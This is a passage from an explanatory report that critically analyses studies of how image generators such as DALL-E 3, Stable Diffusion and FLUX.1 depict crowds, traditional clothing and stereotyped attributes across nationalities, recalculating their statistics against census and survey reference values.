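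Household size is closer than population density to what the pictures show. It suggests how many people might appear in a family photograph and roughly the most who are likely to be at home on an ordinary evening. It is less useful for pictures of a social drink, where friends and colleagues may outnumber relatives. Even a family photograph may include grandparents and cousins who live elsewhere.

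For a kitchen, the ideal reference value is the average number of people in the room over the day. Ignoring visitors, this is the household size multiplied by the share of the day each member spends there. Suppose members of a two-person household each spend 5% of the day in the kitchen, and members of a five-person household each spend 8%. The averages are 0.1 people for the small household and 0.4 for the large one. Both kitchens would be empty most of the time, and more than 10 people in a kitchen would be unusual in any country.

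Time-use surveys ask people what they did during the day and often who was with them, so they could supply these shares, as well as reference values for social drinks. Transport surveys record the number of people per car trip. For wardrobes, plates of food and wall decorations, the natural reference value is zero people.

People photograph kitchens when something is happening in them, or clear everyone out to show the room, so photographs are not a random sample of daily life. A statistic about daily life can show that a crowd of 12 in a kitchen is unusual, but not how often a photographer would choose to photograph one.

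### Eight countries compared

The table below lists eight DALLE Street countries in order of population density, using 2025 figures from Statistics Times. The household column gives broad ranges, which are enough to show where household size does not rise and fall with density.

| Country | People per km² | Average household | Crowding suggested by density | Crowding suggested by household size |
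|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 1,350 | about 4 to 5 | high | high |
| Rwanda | 602 | about 4 to 5 | high | high |
| Netherlands | 545 | below 3 | high | low |
| South Korea | 522 | below 3 | high | low |
| Nigeria | 261 | about 4 to 5 | medium | high |
| Tanzania | 80 | about 4 to 5 | low | high |
| Sweden | 26 | below 3 | low | low |
| Canada | 4.4 | below 3 | low | low |

The countries with large households and those with small households form 16 pairs. In 12 of them, the same country should look more crowded whether the prediction is based on density or household size. The predictions differ in the other four pairs, which match the Netherlands or South Korea with Nigeria or Tanzania. Those four countries are therefore the most useful for telling the two explanations apart. Bangladesh and Canada are of little use for this, because Bangladesh is high on both statistics and Canada is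 low on both.

If the Netherlands follows the European tendency and Tanzania the African one, images of Tanzania would show more people than images of the Netherlands. That order would match household size, since Tanzanian households are about twice as large, but not population density, since the Netherlands is almost seven times as densely populated.

Population density also varies much more between countries than household size does. Bangladesh is about 300 times as densely populated as Canada, and no set of family photographs could show a difference that large. Average household size ranges from 1.8 people in Denmark to 8.4 in Senegal, a difference that pictures can easily show.

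A researcher could get exact household sizes from the United Nations' *Database on Household Size and Composition 2022* (2022), which combines censuses and surveys from 196 countries or areas. Its entries date from 1960 to 2021, so one country's latest figure may be much older than another's. Average households have been shrinking by about half a person per decade, so a 2011 figure could be noticeably too high for pictures made in 2024.

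### Why household size can't explain the crowds

Household size correctly predicts the order of the continents by number of people shown, but it less accurately predicts how many pictures fall into each range. Suppose DALL-E 3 showed one complete household in every picture. A simple model treats a household as one person plus a number of others drawn from a Poisson distribution (a standard distribution for counts).

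When the average household has 2.2 people, 97% of households in this model have fewer than 5 members and almost all the rest have 5 to 10. When the average is 4.5, 54% have fewer than 5, 46% have 5 to 10, and 0.3% have more than 10. If pictures reflected household size, larger households would therefore mean fewer pictures with under 5 people and more with 5 to 10, but still almost none with more than 10. DALL-E 3 instead produced few pictures with 5 to 10 people and many with more than 10.

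Real households vary more than this model allows. In parts of West Africa, for example, several generations or several wives may share a compound. The true share of households with more than 10 members is therefore higher than 0.3% in some countries. But household sizes could produce the pattern in DALLE Street only if that share were many times higher and households of 5 to 10 were rare.

Many of the pictures in the highest bucket probably show something other than a household, such as a market, a celebration or a busy street. The prompt may contribute to this because it was for a "typical scene" of a kitchen or a car, and "scene" suggests a wider, busier view than "a kitchen in Nigeria" would. The wording was the same for every country, so it could explain why there are so many crowds overall but not why they are more common in African pictures.

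Sorting the pictures by scene would test this. If the crowds are mostly in family snapshots and social drinks, DALL-E 3 is showing large gatherings where they are plausible. If they also appear in pictures of kitchens, wardrobes and plates of food, it is adding people where a real photograph would rarely have any.

### How precise the shares are

If 30% of a country's roughly 148 pictures show more than 10 people, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 148), or about 7 percentage points either way. For the 15 or so pictures of a single scene, the margin is about 23 points, so a finding of 30% for Ghanaian kitchens would be compatible with true rates from about 7% to 53%.

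These calculations treat the 148 pictures as one random sample, but the pictures come from ten separate prompts, which makes the country estimates somewhat more precise than calculated. Suppose that 90% of the pictures in two scenes show crowds, compared with 15% in the other eight, and that each scene has the same number of pictures. The overall share is still 30%, but the margin of error falls from 7.4 to 5.6 percentage points because much of the variation is between scenes, and each country has the same ten scenes.

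When two countries each have a share of around 30%, the margin of error for the difference between them is more than 10 percentage points, wider than the margin for either share alone. Rankings are even less reliable. If all 67 countries had a true share of exactly 30%, chance alone would typically put the highest measured share at about 39% and the lowest at about 21%. The country with the most crowded pictures in DALLE Street may therefore rank first partly by chance.

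The difference between continents is much more reliable. DALLE Street has 2,671 pictures of African countries and 2,811 of European ones, so for shares around 30% the margin of error for each continent is less than 2 percentage points. This margin applies only to the countries included, and a different selection from each continent could give a different gap, especially if a few countries account for most of the pictures of crowds.

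None of these margins includes GPT-4V's mistakes. A larger set of pictures would reduce the sampling error, but not any tendency of GPT-4V to overcount people in African scenes.

More pictures would not cost much. Estimating a share of 30% with a margin of error of 3 percentage points takes about 900 pictures. Mukherjee and colleagues spent about $800 on their DALL-E 3 pictures, or 8 cents each, so 900 would have cost about $72 per country. A new study would have to use a current generator and count people in both large and small groups from the start.

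### Collectivism and other explanations

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the pattern may reflect the model representing some societies as collectivist and others as individualistic. In a collectivist society, people see themselves mainly as members of a family or community. The researchers did not test this explanation.

The collectivist explanation also applies outside Africa and Europe. Cross-cultural psychologists usually class South Korea, Indonesia and Guatemala, all included in DALLE Street, as collectivist too, so their pictures should also be crowded. South Korea and the Netherlands make an especially good comparison because their population densities are within 5% of each other and both have small households. If South Korean pictures were more crowded than Dutch ones by clearly more than the 10-point margin, neither density nor household size could explain the difference. If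 they were equally empty, that would be evidence against the collectivist explanation.

Rwanda and the Netherlands also have similar population densities, but Rwandan households are about twice as large. If generators showed many more people in pictures of Rwanda, that would be consistent with an effect of household size or collectivism, or of something that applies only to pictures of Africa.

One such possibility is that the difference comes from the photographs DALL-E 3 learned from. Mukherjee and colleagues, writing about stereotypes in general, note that a Greek person having dinner in Greece is unlikely to mention Greece in the caption, while a tourist may well do so. For many African countries, the captions that name the country may come from travellers, journalists and aid organisations, who often photograph markets, schools and village meetings. Captions that name a European country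 may more often belong to pictures of buildings, landscapes and holiday homes. A generator trained on these two groups of photographs would show more people in Africa even if the captions contained no information about how people live together.

The setting of the pictures could also affect the number of people shown. If DALL-E 3 places African kitchens or cars outdoors more often than others, more passers-by will appear in those pictures. Comparing only the indoor pictures would remove most of this effect. If the gap then disappeared, the setting would explain it without any theory about families or communities.

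These explanations can overlap. Photographers may take pictures of African villages because they see community life as typical of them, and that view may then appear in the captions. A correlation between crowd size and published individualism scores would not distinguish between the two explanations, because countries with high scores also tend to be rich, European or both. Counting the people in each country's training images would be a better test, but OpenAI has not released DALL-E 3's training images.

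### Counting people in real photographs

Comparing the generated pictures with photographs of the same scenes would avoid most of the problems with density and household size. Mukherjee and colleagues had Dollar Street photographs but counted people only in the generated pictures. Running the same GPT-4V instruction on the photographs would have been affordable, since they spent about $700 on GPT-4V and GPT-4 Turbo for all of their experiments. Using the same software for both sets would also cancel out some of its counting errors, if it makes similar mistakes on both.

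A free set of labels for Dollar Street, described in Humans in the Loop's *Diversity in AI*, could help with part of this work. Trainees of the Roia Foundation in Syria drew boxes around everyday objects and tagged the images. The collection they worked on has more than 27,000 photographs from 50 countries. The labels cover household objects, so a study of crowd size would still need someone to mark the people.

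Dollar Street's photographers set out to document objects and rooms, so they may have asked people to step out of the kitchen, and they may have gathered the whole family for a portrait. The absolute numbers of people in the photographs would then reflect those choices, but the differences between countries would still be informative if the photographers worked in much the same way everywhere. For example, if family photographs showed an average of five people in Tanzania and three in the Netherlands, while the generated versions showed 14 and three, the difference between the countries would be two people in the photographs and 11 in the generated images. DALL-E 3 would have exaggerated the difference by nine people.

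The exact counts are more useful than the three buckets for such a comparison. In this example, the Dutch photographs and generated pictures would agree and the Tanzanian ones would not, but the buckets would record only a move from the middle to the top. GPT-4V was instructed to stop exact counting at ten, so a new study would need to ask for estimates of larger crowds. It should also report the share of pictures with no people, which may well be the most common result for real kitchens.

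## Traditional clothing in images of everyday activities

Long robes are impractical for playing soccer in any country. In *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, Alsudais (2025) used everyday activities to study how image generators depict people's clothing. The latest version of the paper covers 206 nationalities, five activities and two generators, DALL-E 3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, with one image per combination, or 2,060 in total. Each image was labelled by hand for traditional attire, meaning clothing that the labeller recognised as customary dress of the country or its region.

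Traditional clothing appeared in 31.07% of DALL-E 3's images and 25.73% of Gemini's, or 28.4% overall. With 1,030 images per generator, the margin of error for the difference is about 4 percentage points, so DALL-E 3 probably shows such clothing more often in these scenes.

### Clothes that don't suit the activity

People can cook in a kaftan, so traditional clothing in a kitchen isn't obviously a mistake. Running in one is harder, so the images of soccer and jogging have a second label, "impractical". Applying this label doesn't require knowing how people in a country usually dress.

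Clothing was impractical in 15.9% of the sports images (13.6% for DALL-E 3 and 18.21% for Gemini). Gemini showed less traditional clothing overall but more impractical clothing in sports. The difference in sports could be due to chance, because with 412 sports images per generator, its margin of error is about 5 percentage points.

An earlier version of the paper sets out the labelling rules. That version covered only DALL-E 3 and two scenes, a couple cooking at home and a group playing soccer in a public park. An image counted as traditional if anyone in it wore traditional clothing, including spectators at the soccer match. It counted as impractical only if a player wore something unsuitable, such as a business suit. An image could therefore get one label without the other, for example if only a spectator wore a robe or if a player wore a suit.

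Labelling clothing "impractical" still involves judgement. People play casual games in jeans or loose robes, and a labeller picturing professional soccer will be stricter than one picturing a kickabout after work.

The earlier version also repeated the experiment over time:

| DALL-E 3 images | Cooking, traditional | Soccer, traditional | Soccer, impractical |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024, 114 countries | 57.0% | 28.1% | 19.3% |
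| February 2025, same 114 countries | 50.9% | 22.8% | 14.9% |
| February 2025, 208 countries | 52.9% | 27.4% | 17.3% |

Among the 114 countries in both rounds, all three shares fell by 4 to 6 percentage points from the first round to the second. This is weak evidence of a change, because with one image per country the margins of error are 10 points or more. The totals were similar in the two separate rounds.

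One image per combination of country, activity and generator is enough for totals but not for individual countries. The latest version has ten images for each country, so a share of 50% has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points. Any conclusion about a single combination relies on one picture, as with BuzzFeed's Barbies. Refusals also affected the earlier sample, because OpenAI's system raised a safety flag whenever a prompt mentioned South Sudan.

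### Differences between regions

In the latest version, traditional attire appeared in 70.4% of images for the Middle East and North Africa and 65.0% for South Asia. The Middle East and North Africa has about a tenth of the countries but accounts for roughly a quarter of the images with traditional attire. Alsudais used the World Bank's regions, which include at most eight countries in South Asia, so the 65.0% figure is based on 80 images or fewer.

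A chi-square test checks whether differences like these are larger than chance would produce. It compares each count with the count expected if region made no difference:

expected count = (row total × column total) / N

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

N is the total number of images. This simple soccer example uses percentages from the earlier version to compare the Middle East and North Africa with everywhere else. Expected counts are in brackets.

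| Region | Traditional | Not traditional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East and North Africa | 17 (5.8) | 4 (15.2) | 21 |
| All other countries | 40 (51.2) | 147 (135.8) | 187 |

The sum is about 33.7. For a table of this size, chance alone would produce a sum above 3.84 less than 5% of the time, so the difference is very unlikely to be an accident.

A large χ² doesn't necessarily mean a strong relationship. With ten times as many images and the same percentages, χ² would be ten times as large. Cramér's V removes this effect of sample size:

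V = √(χ² / (N × (k − 1)))

where k is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. V is 0 when there is no relationship and 1 when it is as strong as possible. In the example it is √(33.7/208), or 0.40, a fairly strong relationship for a comparison of one region with the rest of the world.

The usual chi-square calculation is unreliable when expected counts are small, and a common rule requires at least 5. For impractical soccer clothing, the expected count for the Middle East and North Africa is 3.6, and the actual count was 11 out of 21. Alsudais tried merging regions, but found that some expected counts were still too low and ran no test for that label. Fisher's exact test has no minimum and would have worked. When this region is compared with the rest, the test gives a probability of about 1 in 10,000 that a count of 11 or more would occur by chance.

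Merging regions also hides differences. The earlier version combined South Asia with East Asia and the Pacific, and it combined North America with Latin America. None of the North American images had any of the three labels, but the World Bank's North America contains only Bermuda, Canada and the United States.

The larger sample in the latest version solves the problem of small counts for many comparisons, but it also introduces dependence between images of the same country. A generator that puts Yemeni cooks in robes, for example, will probably put Yemeni joggers in robes too. A test that pools all ten images of Yemen treats them as independent evidence about the Middle East, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Shuffling the region labels among whole countries, rather than among images, would avoid this.

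Income is also related to clothing. The share of images with traditional attire was 53.3% for low-income countries. Since most low-income countries are in sub-Saharan Africa, this relationship may partly reflect regional differences. In the earlier soccer images, the relationship with region was clear (p < 0.001), while the one with income was borderline (p = 0.0501). Comparing rich Gulf states with poor countries in the same region would help to separate the two explanations.

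Zhao and Liu (2025), in *Visual Orientalism in the AI Era*, generated 396 images with GPT-Image-1, Midjourney and Google's Nano Banana, one per generator for each combination of 12 countries and 11 subjects, such as women, festivals and cities. Four vision-language models rated how modern each image looked on a scale from 1 to 5. Of the images of the seven non-Western countries, 34% were mostly or entirely traditional, compared with 3% for the five Western countries. Images of non-Western women had the lowest average rating, at 2.40, compared with 2.79 for non-Western men and about 3.1 for both Western women and Western men.

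These ratings cover buildings and scenery as well as clothes. The result for women is also less certain than the paper suggests. The degrees of freedom in its statistical test correspond to 264 data points, but the researchers generated only 72 pictures of women and men. They may have counted ratings of the same picture more than once.

### The word "traditional" in revised prompts

Some of the traditional clothing in DALL-E 3's images may come from OpenAI's language model, which revises the prompts. For a couple from Saudi Arabia cooking at home, the model wrote that they wore traditional Saudi attire and were preparing a traditional Saudi dish. According to the latest version of Alsudais's paper, the word "traditional" appears in 50.3% of the revised prompts for images labelled as traditional and 16.6% of those for other images.

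The word "traditional" and traditional attire clearly tend to occur together, but almost half of the images with such attire came from revised prompts without the word. The evidence is stronger in the earlier version, where only 9 of the 208 revised soccer prompts contained "traditional" but 57 soccer images showed traditional attire. Something other than that word must have led to the attire in at least 48 of these images, possibly other wording in the revised prompts. One soccer prompt asked for people to be dressed for the sport "while also reflecting their cultural context", and the clothing in the resulting image was both traditional and impractical.

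Cooking showed the opposite pattern. The word "traditional" appeared in 184 revised prompts, but only 110 images showed traditional attire, perhaps because in many prompts the word described the food or the kitchen. A better analysis would count only phrases about clothing.

Even then, the language model may add such phrases for countries whose people DALL-E 3 would have shown in traditional clothing anyway. Finding the cause requires an experiment that changes only the revised prompt.

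### Higher automatic scores for traditional clothes

Alsudais also automatically scored how well the images matched their captions. Images with traditional clothing scored higher when the caption named the country, but this advantage shrank or reversed when the caption left the name out. The prompts had not asked for traditional clothing.

The earlier version used CLIP to score every DALL-E 3 image against several captions. The table shows average cosine similarities multiplied by 100 for pairs of captions that differ only in whether they name the country.

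| Caption | Traditional attire | Other attire | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couple cooking at home, country named | 31.00 | 28.79 | +2.21 |
| Couple cooking at home, no country | 30.14 | 28.88 | +1.26 |
| Group playing soccer in a park, country named | 28.01 | 27.57 | +0.44 |
| Group playing soccer in a park, no country | 27.27 | 27.79 | −0.52 |

Naming the country shifted the difference by almost one point in favour of traditional clothing for both activities. For cooking, the difference was statistically significant even when the country was not named. The images with traditional clothing may have shown more food or busier kitchens, so CLIP could have been responding to something other than clothing.

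Neither soccer difference in the table was significant. With a shorter soccer caption that named the country but not the park, images of ordinary clothing scored 0.65 points higher, a significant difference in the other direction. That was the only significant result in ten soccer comparisons, so it may be due to chance. The evidence from this version is much stronger for cooking than for soccer.

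The comparison also can't separate the effect of clothing from the effect of country, since most of the images with traditional clothing come from different countries than the others. CLIP might score a caption about Morocco higher than one about Monaco, regardless of what the people wear. Scoring several images of the same country, some with traditional clothing and some without, would avoid this problem.

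### What the scores mean for audits and training

According to *CuRe* (2025), some earlier audits of cultural accuracy scored an image by how close it was to the sentence "This image is culturally relevant to" followed by the name of a region. Such an audit could give a generator a better score for putting everyone in folk costume.

Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka (2025), in *Culture in Action*, tested automatic scores such as CLIP's on images of social activities in 16 countries. One example is an Indonesian version of rock-paper-scissors in which the hand signs stand for an elephant, an ant and a man. CLIP scored a picture with actual elephants higher than a more faithful one. In general, images with more exaggerated stereotypes got higher automatic scores but lower ratings from people from those countries.

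People of the relevant nationality rated how well each image showed the activity in their country. These ratings had a correlation of 0.15 with PickScore, 0.14 with VQAScore and −0.08 with ImageReward, which are three widely used automatic scores. Agreement between two raters from the same country was 0.58, which is a realistic upper limit for an automatic score. A new measure that checks for expected details, wrong details and exaggeration had a correlation of 0.47 with the ratings.

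That measure still partly depends on CLIP. To decide what counts as exaggerated, Malakouti and colleagues compared generated images with real ones from Google. They collected 20 candidates for each prompt and kept the five with the highest CLIP scores. If CLIP gives stereotyped pictures higher scores, the real images they kept will be more stereotyped than the ones they dropped, and the generated images will seem less exaggerated than they are.

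Other studies found that CLIP scores are a poor substitute for people's judgements. In *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), generators edited cultural images five times in a row. The average CLIP score rose slightly, from 3.0 to 3.2, while people's quality ratings fell by 44.2%. For generated videos, *CultureScore* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.22 between CLIP scores and the judgements of 45 people from nine countries, though the correlation was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

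The effect on training could be more serious, because training changes the images users get. Developers can have a generator make several images, score them automatically, and adjust it to produce more like the highest-scoring ones. Suppose half of a generator's images of a couple from some country show traditional attire, and that the difference in CLIP scores for cooking holds within the country. A randomly chosen traditional image would then score higher than a randomly chosen other image about 76% of the time. Always keeping the higher-scoring of two images would raise the share of traditional attire from 50% to 63% without anyone requesting it, and repeated rounds would raise it further.

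Developers also use reward models, which learn from people's choices between images and can pick up those people's tastes. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) describes one such case, in which reward models favour attractive faces. ImageReward was less affected, possibly because its instructions to raters emphasised personal preference less. Nobody seems to have run the same test for clothing.

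Chang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, trained a reward model to judge cultural details, using pairs of images in which people had rated one as a better cultural fit. They instructed it to penalise generic stereotypes. It chose the higher-rated image in 83.49% of pairs, compared with 76.83% for VQAScore and 72.54% for GPT-4o. Part of this advantage probably comes from training on pairs from the same benchmark. They also left out the 9% of pairs with the closest ratings, which would have been the hardest to judge.

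### The same clothes for every activity

In *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025) checked whether clothing changes with the activity in images of people from 16 countries. By exoticism they mean that a generator exaggerates some features of a culture at the expense of accurate details, and keeps doing so when the prompt changes. They combined each country with "person", "man" and "woman" and with ten activities, including hiking, flying, cooking, working and grocery shopping, to make 480 prompts for Stable Diffusion XL. They also made some images with DALL-E 3.

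For each country, the researchers used the cosine similarity of CLIP embeddings to compare images of a person from that country doing an activity with images of a person from that country doing nothing in particular. A high score means that the activity changed the picture little, which the researchers interpret as the same clothes appearing regardless of the activity.

The average similarity was 0.40 for the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and 0.74 for the other 13 countries. Papua New Guinea had the highest average (0.88), followed by Sudan (0.81). The images repeatedly showed Sudanese people in white robes and turbans, including on flights, buying groceries and cooking. The score for Sudan was 0.92 for hiking and 0.89 for being at work, but only 0.71 for sports. Mexicans often still wore sombreros, and some Egyptians wore a nemes, the striped headcloth of the pharaohs,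 while cooking or on a flight.

These scores are based on the whole picture, so if Sudanese hikers and Sudanese people in general both appear in front of sand, the similarity will be high whatever they wear. The researchers looked through the images for misleading scores and found none, but comparing only the clothed parts of each picture would be a more direct test.

The study also needs to measure how similar each country's plain images are to one another. If two pictures of "a person from the USA" typically have a similarity of only 0.4, an average of 0.36 across the American activities would mean the activity made almost no difference. But if two plain pictures of Sudanese people have a similarity of 0.95, an average of 0.81 would reflect a real change. Dividing each score by the similarity among the plain images would make the countries easier to compare.

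Ghosh and colleagues argue that CLIP adds no further bias because Stable Diffusion already uses it, but this overlap is a weakness, as it was in Bianchi and colleagues' test of front doors. The number of images is also unclear. The main text gives 25 per prompt, which would make 12,000 for the 480 prompts, but the appendix gives two runs per prompt, or 960 images.

Some of the most convincing examples don't depend on the scores. When the researchers asked Stable Diffusion for Indigenous Americans wearing caps, it still showed them in feathered headgear, while it showed other Americans in baseball caps. A Muslim Indian surgeon wore a religious skullcap during an operation, while a Hindu surgeon wore a surgical cap. These errors are much easier to identify because the prompt or the job calls for particular headgear.

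The study also includes pictures from Kalaido.ai, an Indian generator that accepts prompts in English and 17 Indian languages. These pictures showed Indian men and women in varied, ordinary clothes while they cooked, hiked, flew and played soccer. This suggests that a generator can show Indians in different clothes for different activities. However, the paper shows only six of these pictures and gives no similarity scores for them, so readers cannot tell how typical they are or whether local training data explains the varied clothing.

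### Who decides what is traditional

Alsudais wrote the nationality study alone, and the earlier version reports no second labeller or measure of agreement. A labeller who knows that a picture is meant to show Oman may also be more likely to consider a long shirt traditional. Having several people label the images without seeing the country names would reduce this problem, at least for pictures without obvious landmarks.

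The definition of traditional clothing also matters. The earlier version's rules counted clothing from a neighbouring country as traditional. This avoided the need to define national dress for more than 200 countries, but it put accurate and inaccurate clothing in the same category, so a Tunisian got the same label in Tunisian dress as in Saudi dress.

The "traditional" category also fits some countries better than others. Shirts, suits and jeans have Western origins, but a labeller will see them as ordinary modern clothes in a picture of Canadians. Part of the gap between regions therefore comes from how the category is defined. The "impractical" label is fairer in this respect, because a suit on a soccer field is impractical in any country.

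People from the countries depicted can judge whether clothing looks right, though they may not agree. In *CulturalFrames* (2025), raters from several countries marked between 10% and 16% of each generator's images as stereotypical. These figures can't be compared with the 28.4% for traditional attire, because a rater may find traditional clothes suitable for a wedding and see a stereotype in a picture where everyone wears jeans. *Back to the communities* involves people in designing the evaluation itself, through workshops with 59 participants from 19 countries.

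### People do wear these clothes

Many people do dress this way, which is one objection to all of these results. White robes are everyday wear for many men in Saudi Arabia and Sudan, and many women in India wear saris at home. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that robes and turbans are common in Sudan because of the heat and for religious reasons, but they object that the images show no other clothing.

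The reply is strongest for cooking and weakest for soccer and jogging, since even people who usually wear robes often change for sport. It is also more convincing for some countries than others. Traditional clothing in 70% of cooking images might be reasonable for Saudi Arabia but far too high for Lebanon, and the regional average combines the two.

Alsudais has no figures on how often people wear such clothes during each activity, so the 28.4% measures how common traditional attire is in the images but not how far that exceeds how common it is in real life. Surveys in some countries have covered headscarves, but hardly ever what people wear to cook or jog.

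Even a good survey figure would need converting, because these labels count images rather than people. If 5% of people wore traditional attire and everyone in a picture dressed independently, about 10% of pictures of couples and 40% of pictures of ten people would include at least one person in traditional attire. Soccer images could therefore have a high share even if each person in them were dressed realistically. The same applies to countries whose pictures show more people, as DALL-E 3's African pictures tend to. Labelling each person separately would make the shares comparable with survey data.

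## Attributes of people in the images compared with census and survey figures

*OASIS Uncovers* compares the people in generated pictures with real populations by calculating a stereotype score for each attribute:

score = max(0, P − P*)

P is the attribute's share in the generated images, and P*, the reference value, is its share among real people of that nationality. The score is zero if the attribute is less common in the images than in real life. The researchers generated 2,000 images per nationality with each of three models (Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1) and published scores for Iranians, Indians and Mexicans.

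The score doesn't count under-representation because the study defines a stereotype as a belief that generalises a trait to a whole group. A generator that makes most doctors women is biased, but it doesn't repeat the stereotype that doctors are men. Leaving out under-representation makes the results depend on which attributes are listed. Only 31.6% of FLUX.1's pictures of Indians show men, compared with a reference value of 51%, so "man" scores 0. If the list had contained "woman", the same pictures would have scored 19.4.

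The researchers asked ChatGPT for at least 15 possible stereotypes per nationality, each with one sentence describing the attribute as present and another describing it as absent. For Tunisians, one pair contrasts traditional Tunisian clothing with modern Western clothing. CLIP then determines which sentence is closer to each image. An image that fits neither sentence still counts as one or the other, and attributes that ChatGPT didn't list are not scored.

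The study's formula for P multiplies the probabilities for all 2,000 images. This would almost always give a result very close to 0% or 100%, so the published percentages are presumably simple shares of images.

### Turbans in pictures of Iranians

According to *OASIS Uncovers*, 0.2% of Iranians wear a turban. That would be four images out of 2,000.

| Model | Images with a turban | Share | Stereotype score |
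|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 546 | 27.3% | 27.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 1,380 | 69.0% | 68.8 |
| FLUX.1 | 764 | 38.2% | 38.0 |

With 2,000 images, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. If the target had been an even split of 50%, Stable Diffusion 2 and FLUX.1 would have appeared to show too few turbans.

The study cites no source for the 0.2%, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. If 5% of Iranians wore turbans, the scores would still be 22.3, 64.0 and 33.2.

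CLIP's mistakes matter more for rare attributes. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, CLIP was right about hats 96% of the time, but the researchers didn't test it on turbans. If it wrongly saw a turban on 4% of people without one, even a perfectly realistic set of pictures would get a score of about 4. Errors of this size are far too small to explain the scores in the table.

### Sex, age and facial hair

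The table below shows the percentage of images with each attribute, as CLIP classified them.

| Attribute | Reference | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian: man | 50 | 98.0 | 99.8 | 83.6 |
| Iranian: old | 40 | 93.2 | 87.0 | 66.5 |
| Iranian: beard | 34 | 96.6 | 99.7 | 83.5 |
| Indian: man | 51 | 78.5 | 78.1 | 31.6 |
| Indian: moustache | 25 | 17.7 | 12.4 | 25.9 |
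| Mexican: man | 48 | 95.1 | 85.0 | 50.1 |
| Mexican: moustache | 25 | 77.8 | 34.1 | 84.7 |

The clearest improvement was in the share of men in images of Mexicans, which fell from 95.1% to almost exactly the reference value. For Iranians, Stable Diffusion 3 did worse than its predecessor on the shares of men, beards and turbans.

The researchers conclude that newer models generally have lower scores. The average over all 15 published attributes does fall, from 29.5 for Stable Diffusion 2 to 24.4 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 23.6 for FLUX.1 (with one subtraction error in the study's table corrected). But FLUX.1 scored lower than Stable Diffusion 2 on only seven attributes and higher on the other eight, so its lower average comes from a few large improvements.

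Some of the scores partly measure the same problem. Most of FLUX.1's beard score for Iran, for example, is due to the shortage of women in its pictures. If half the pictured people were women and the men stayed as they are, the score would fall from 49.5 to about 16. The rest arises because almost every Iranian man in the pictures has a beard, while the reference values imply that 68% of Iranian men have one.

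The moustache result for Mexicans can't be right. CLIP labelled 84.7% of FLUX.1's pictures as showing a moustache but only 50.1% as showing a man, so at least 34.6% would have to show women with moustaches. CLIP probably mislabelled many of these pictures. If only men have moustaches and CLIP labelled the sexes correctly, the score can be at most about 25, not the published 59.7. CLIP was 94.8% accurate for moustaches on CelebA, but most people in that collection don't have one, so always answering "no" would also have been right most of the time.

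Naming a nationality in the prompt can also undo a newer model's improvement in gender balance. In a smaller test with 100 pictures per prompt, the share of men among doctors fell from 93% in Stable Diffusion 2 to 78% in Stable Diffusion 3. But Stable Diffusion 3 produced 98% men for "Indian doctor" and 100% for "Iranian doctor". The study has no figures for the actual share of men among Indian or Iranian doctors, so its results can't be used to measure how far these pictures are from reality.

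### How old is "old"?

The reference value of 40% for "old" Iranians is given without a source or a minimum age for counting as old. CLIP only compared each picture with descriptions of an old person and a young person, so its results don't establish a minimum age either.

*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) cites United Nations figures showing that 62.7% of the world's population was under 40 in 2024, which leaves 37.3% aged 40 or over. As a rough guide, then, 40% of people in a country with a typical age structure would be "old" only if old age began at about 40.

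If "old" means 60 or over, a reference value of 40% is far too high for Iran, where roughly a tenth of people are that old. Lowering it to 10% would raise FLUX.1's score from 26.5 to 56.5 and Stable Diffusion 2's from 53.2 to 83.2. But CLIP may also label some people in their forties and fifties as old, so the reference value and the classifier need the same age limit. Testing CLIP on photographs of people of known ages would show the age at which it starts labelling them old.

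### A guess of 50% for clothing

For attributes without precise statistics, such as traditional clothing, the researchers treated wearing the item as a choice and set the reference value at 50%. This makes it much too easy for a generator to get a low score. The next table shows the scores for sombreros recalculated with a reference value of 1%, which is also a guess but a more plausible one.

| Model | Pictures of Mexicans with a sombrero | Score with a 50% reference | Score with a 1% reference |
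|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 56.6% | 6.6 | 55.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 17.6% | 0 | 16.6 |
| FLUX.1 | 58.6% | 8.6 | 57.6 |

The choice of reference value determines whether one of FLUX.1's problems with pictures of Mexicans appears to be among its smaller ones or among its largest. The 50% rule also has an odd implication for hats. The study assumes that half of Mexicans wear a hat and half wear a sombrero, which would mean that every hat worn in Mexico is a sombrero, since a sombrero is a hat.

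The assumption works better for forehead marks in India. According to Pew Research Center, 84% of Hindu women wear a bindi and 53% of Hindu men wear a tilak. The Quint gives the Hindu share of the adult population as 81%, based on the 2011 census. If 51% of adults are men, Hindus with one of these marks make up

0.81 × (0.51 × 0.53 + 0.49 × 0.84) ≈ 55%

of Indian adults. People of other religions may raise this slightly. Using 55% instead of 50% lowers each score by about 5 points, so FLUX.1, with marks in 86.7% of its pictures, still shows far too many.

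The expected share also depends on the sexes of the people shown, because bindis are more common among Hindu women than tilaks are among Hindu men. With FLUX.1's mix of 31.6% men and 68.4% women, the same calculation gives about 60%. The share at any given moment may be lower, since people who say they wear a tilak may do so only on some days.

Survey data can also replace guesses about head coverings in India. The Quint reports that 61% of Indian women cover their heads outside the home, including 59% of Hindu, 89% of Muslim and 86% of Sikh women. Customs vary widely by region. In the Northeast, only 29% of Hindu women cover their heads, and 21% of Hindu men wear a tilak. A generator could match the national figure but miss these differences, for example by showing head coverings as often in images of women in Assam as in images of women in Rajasthan.

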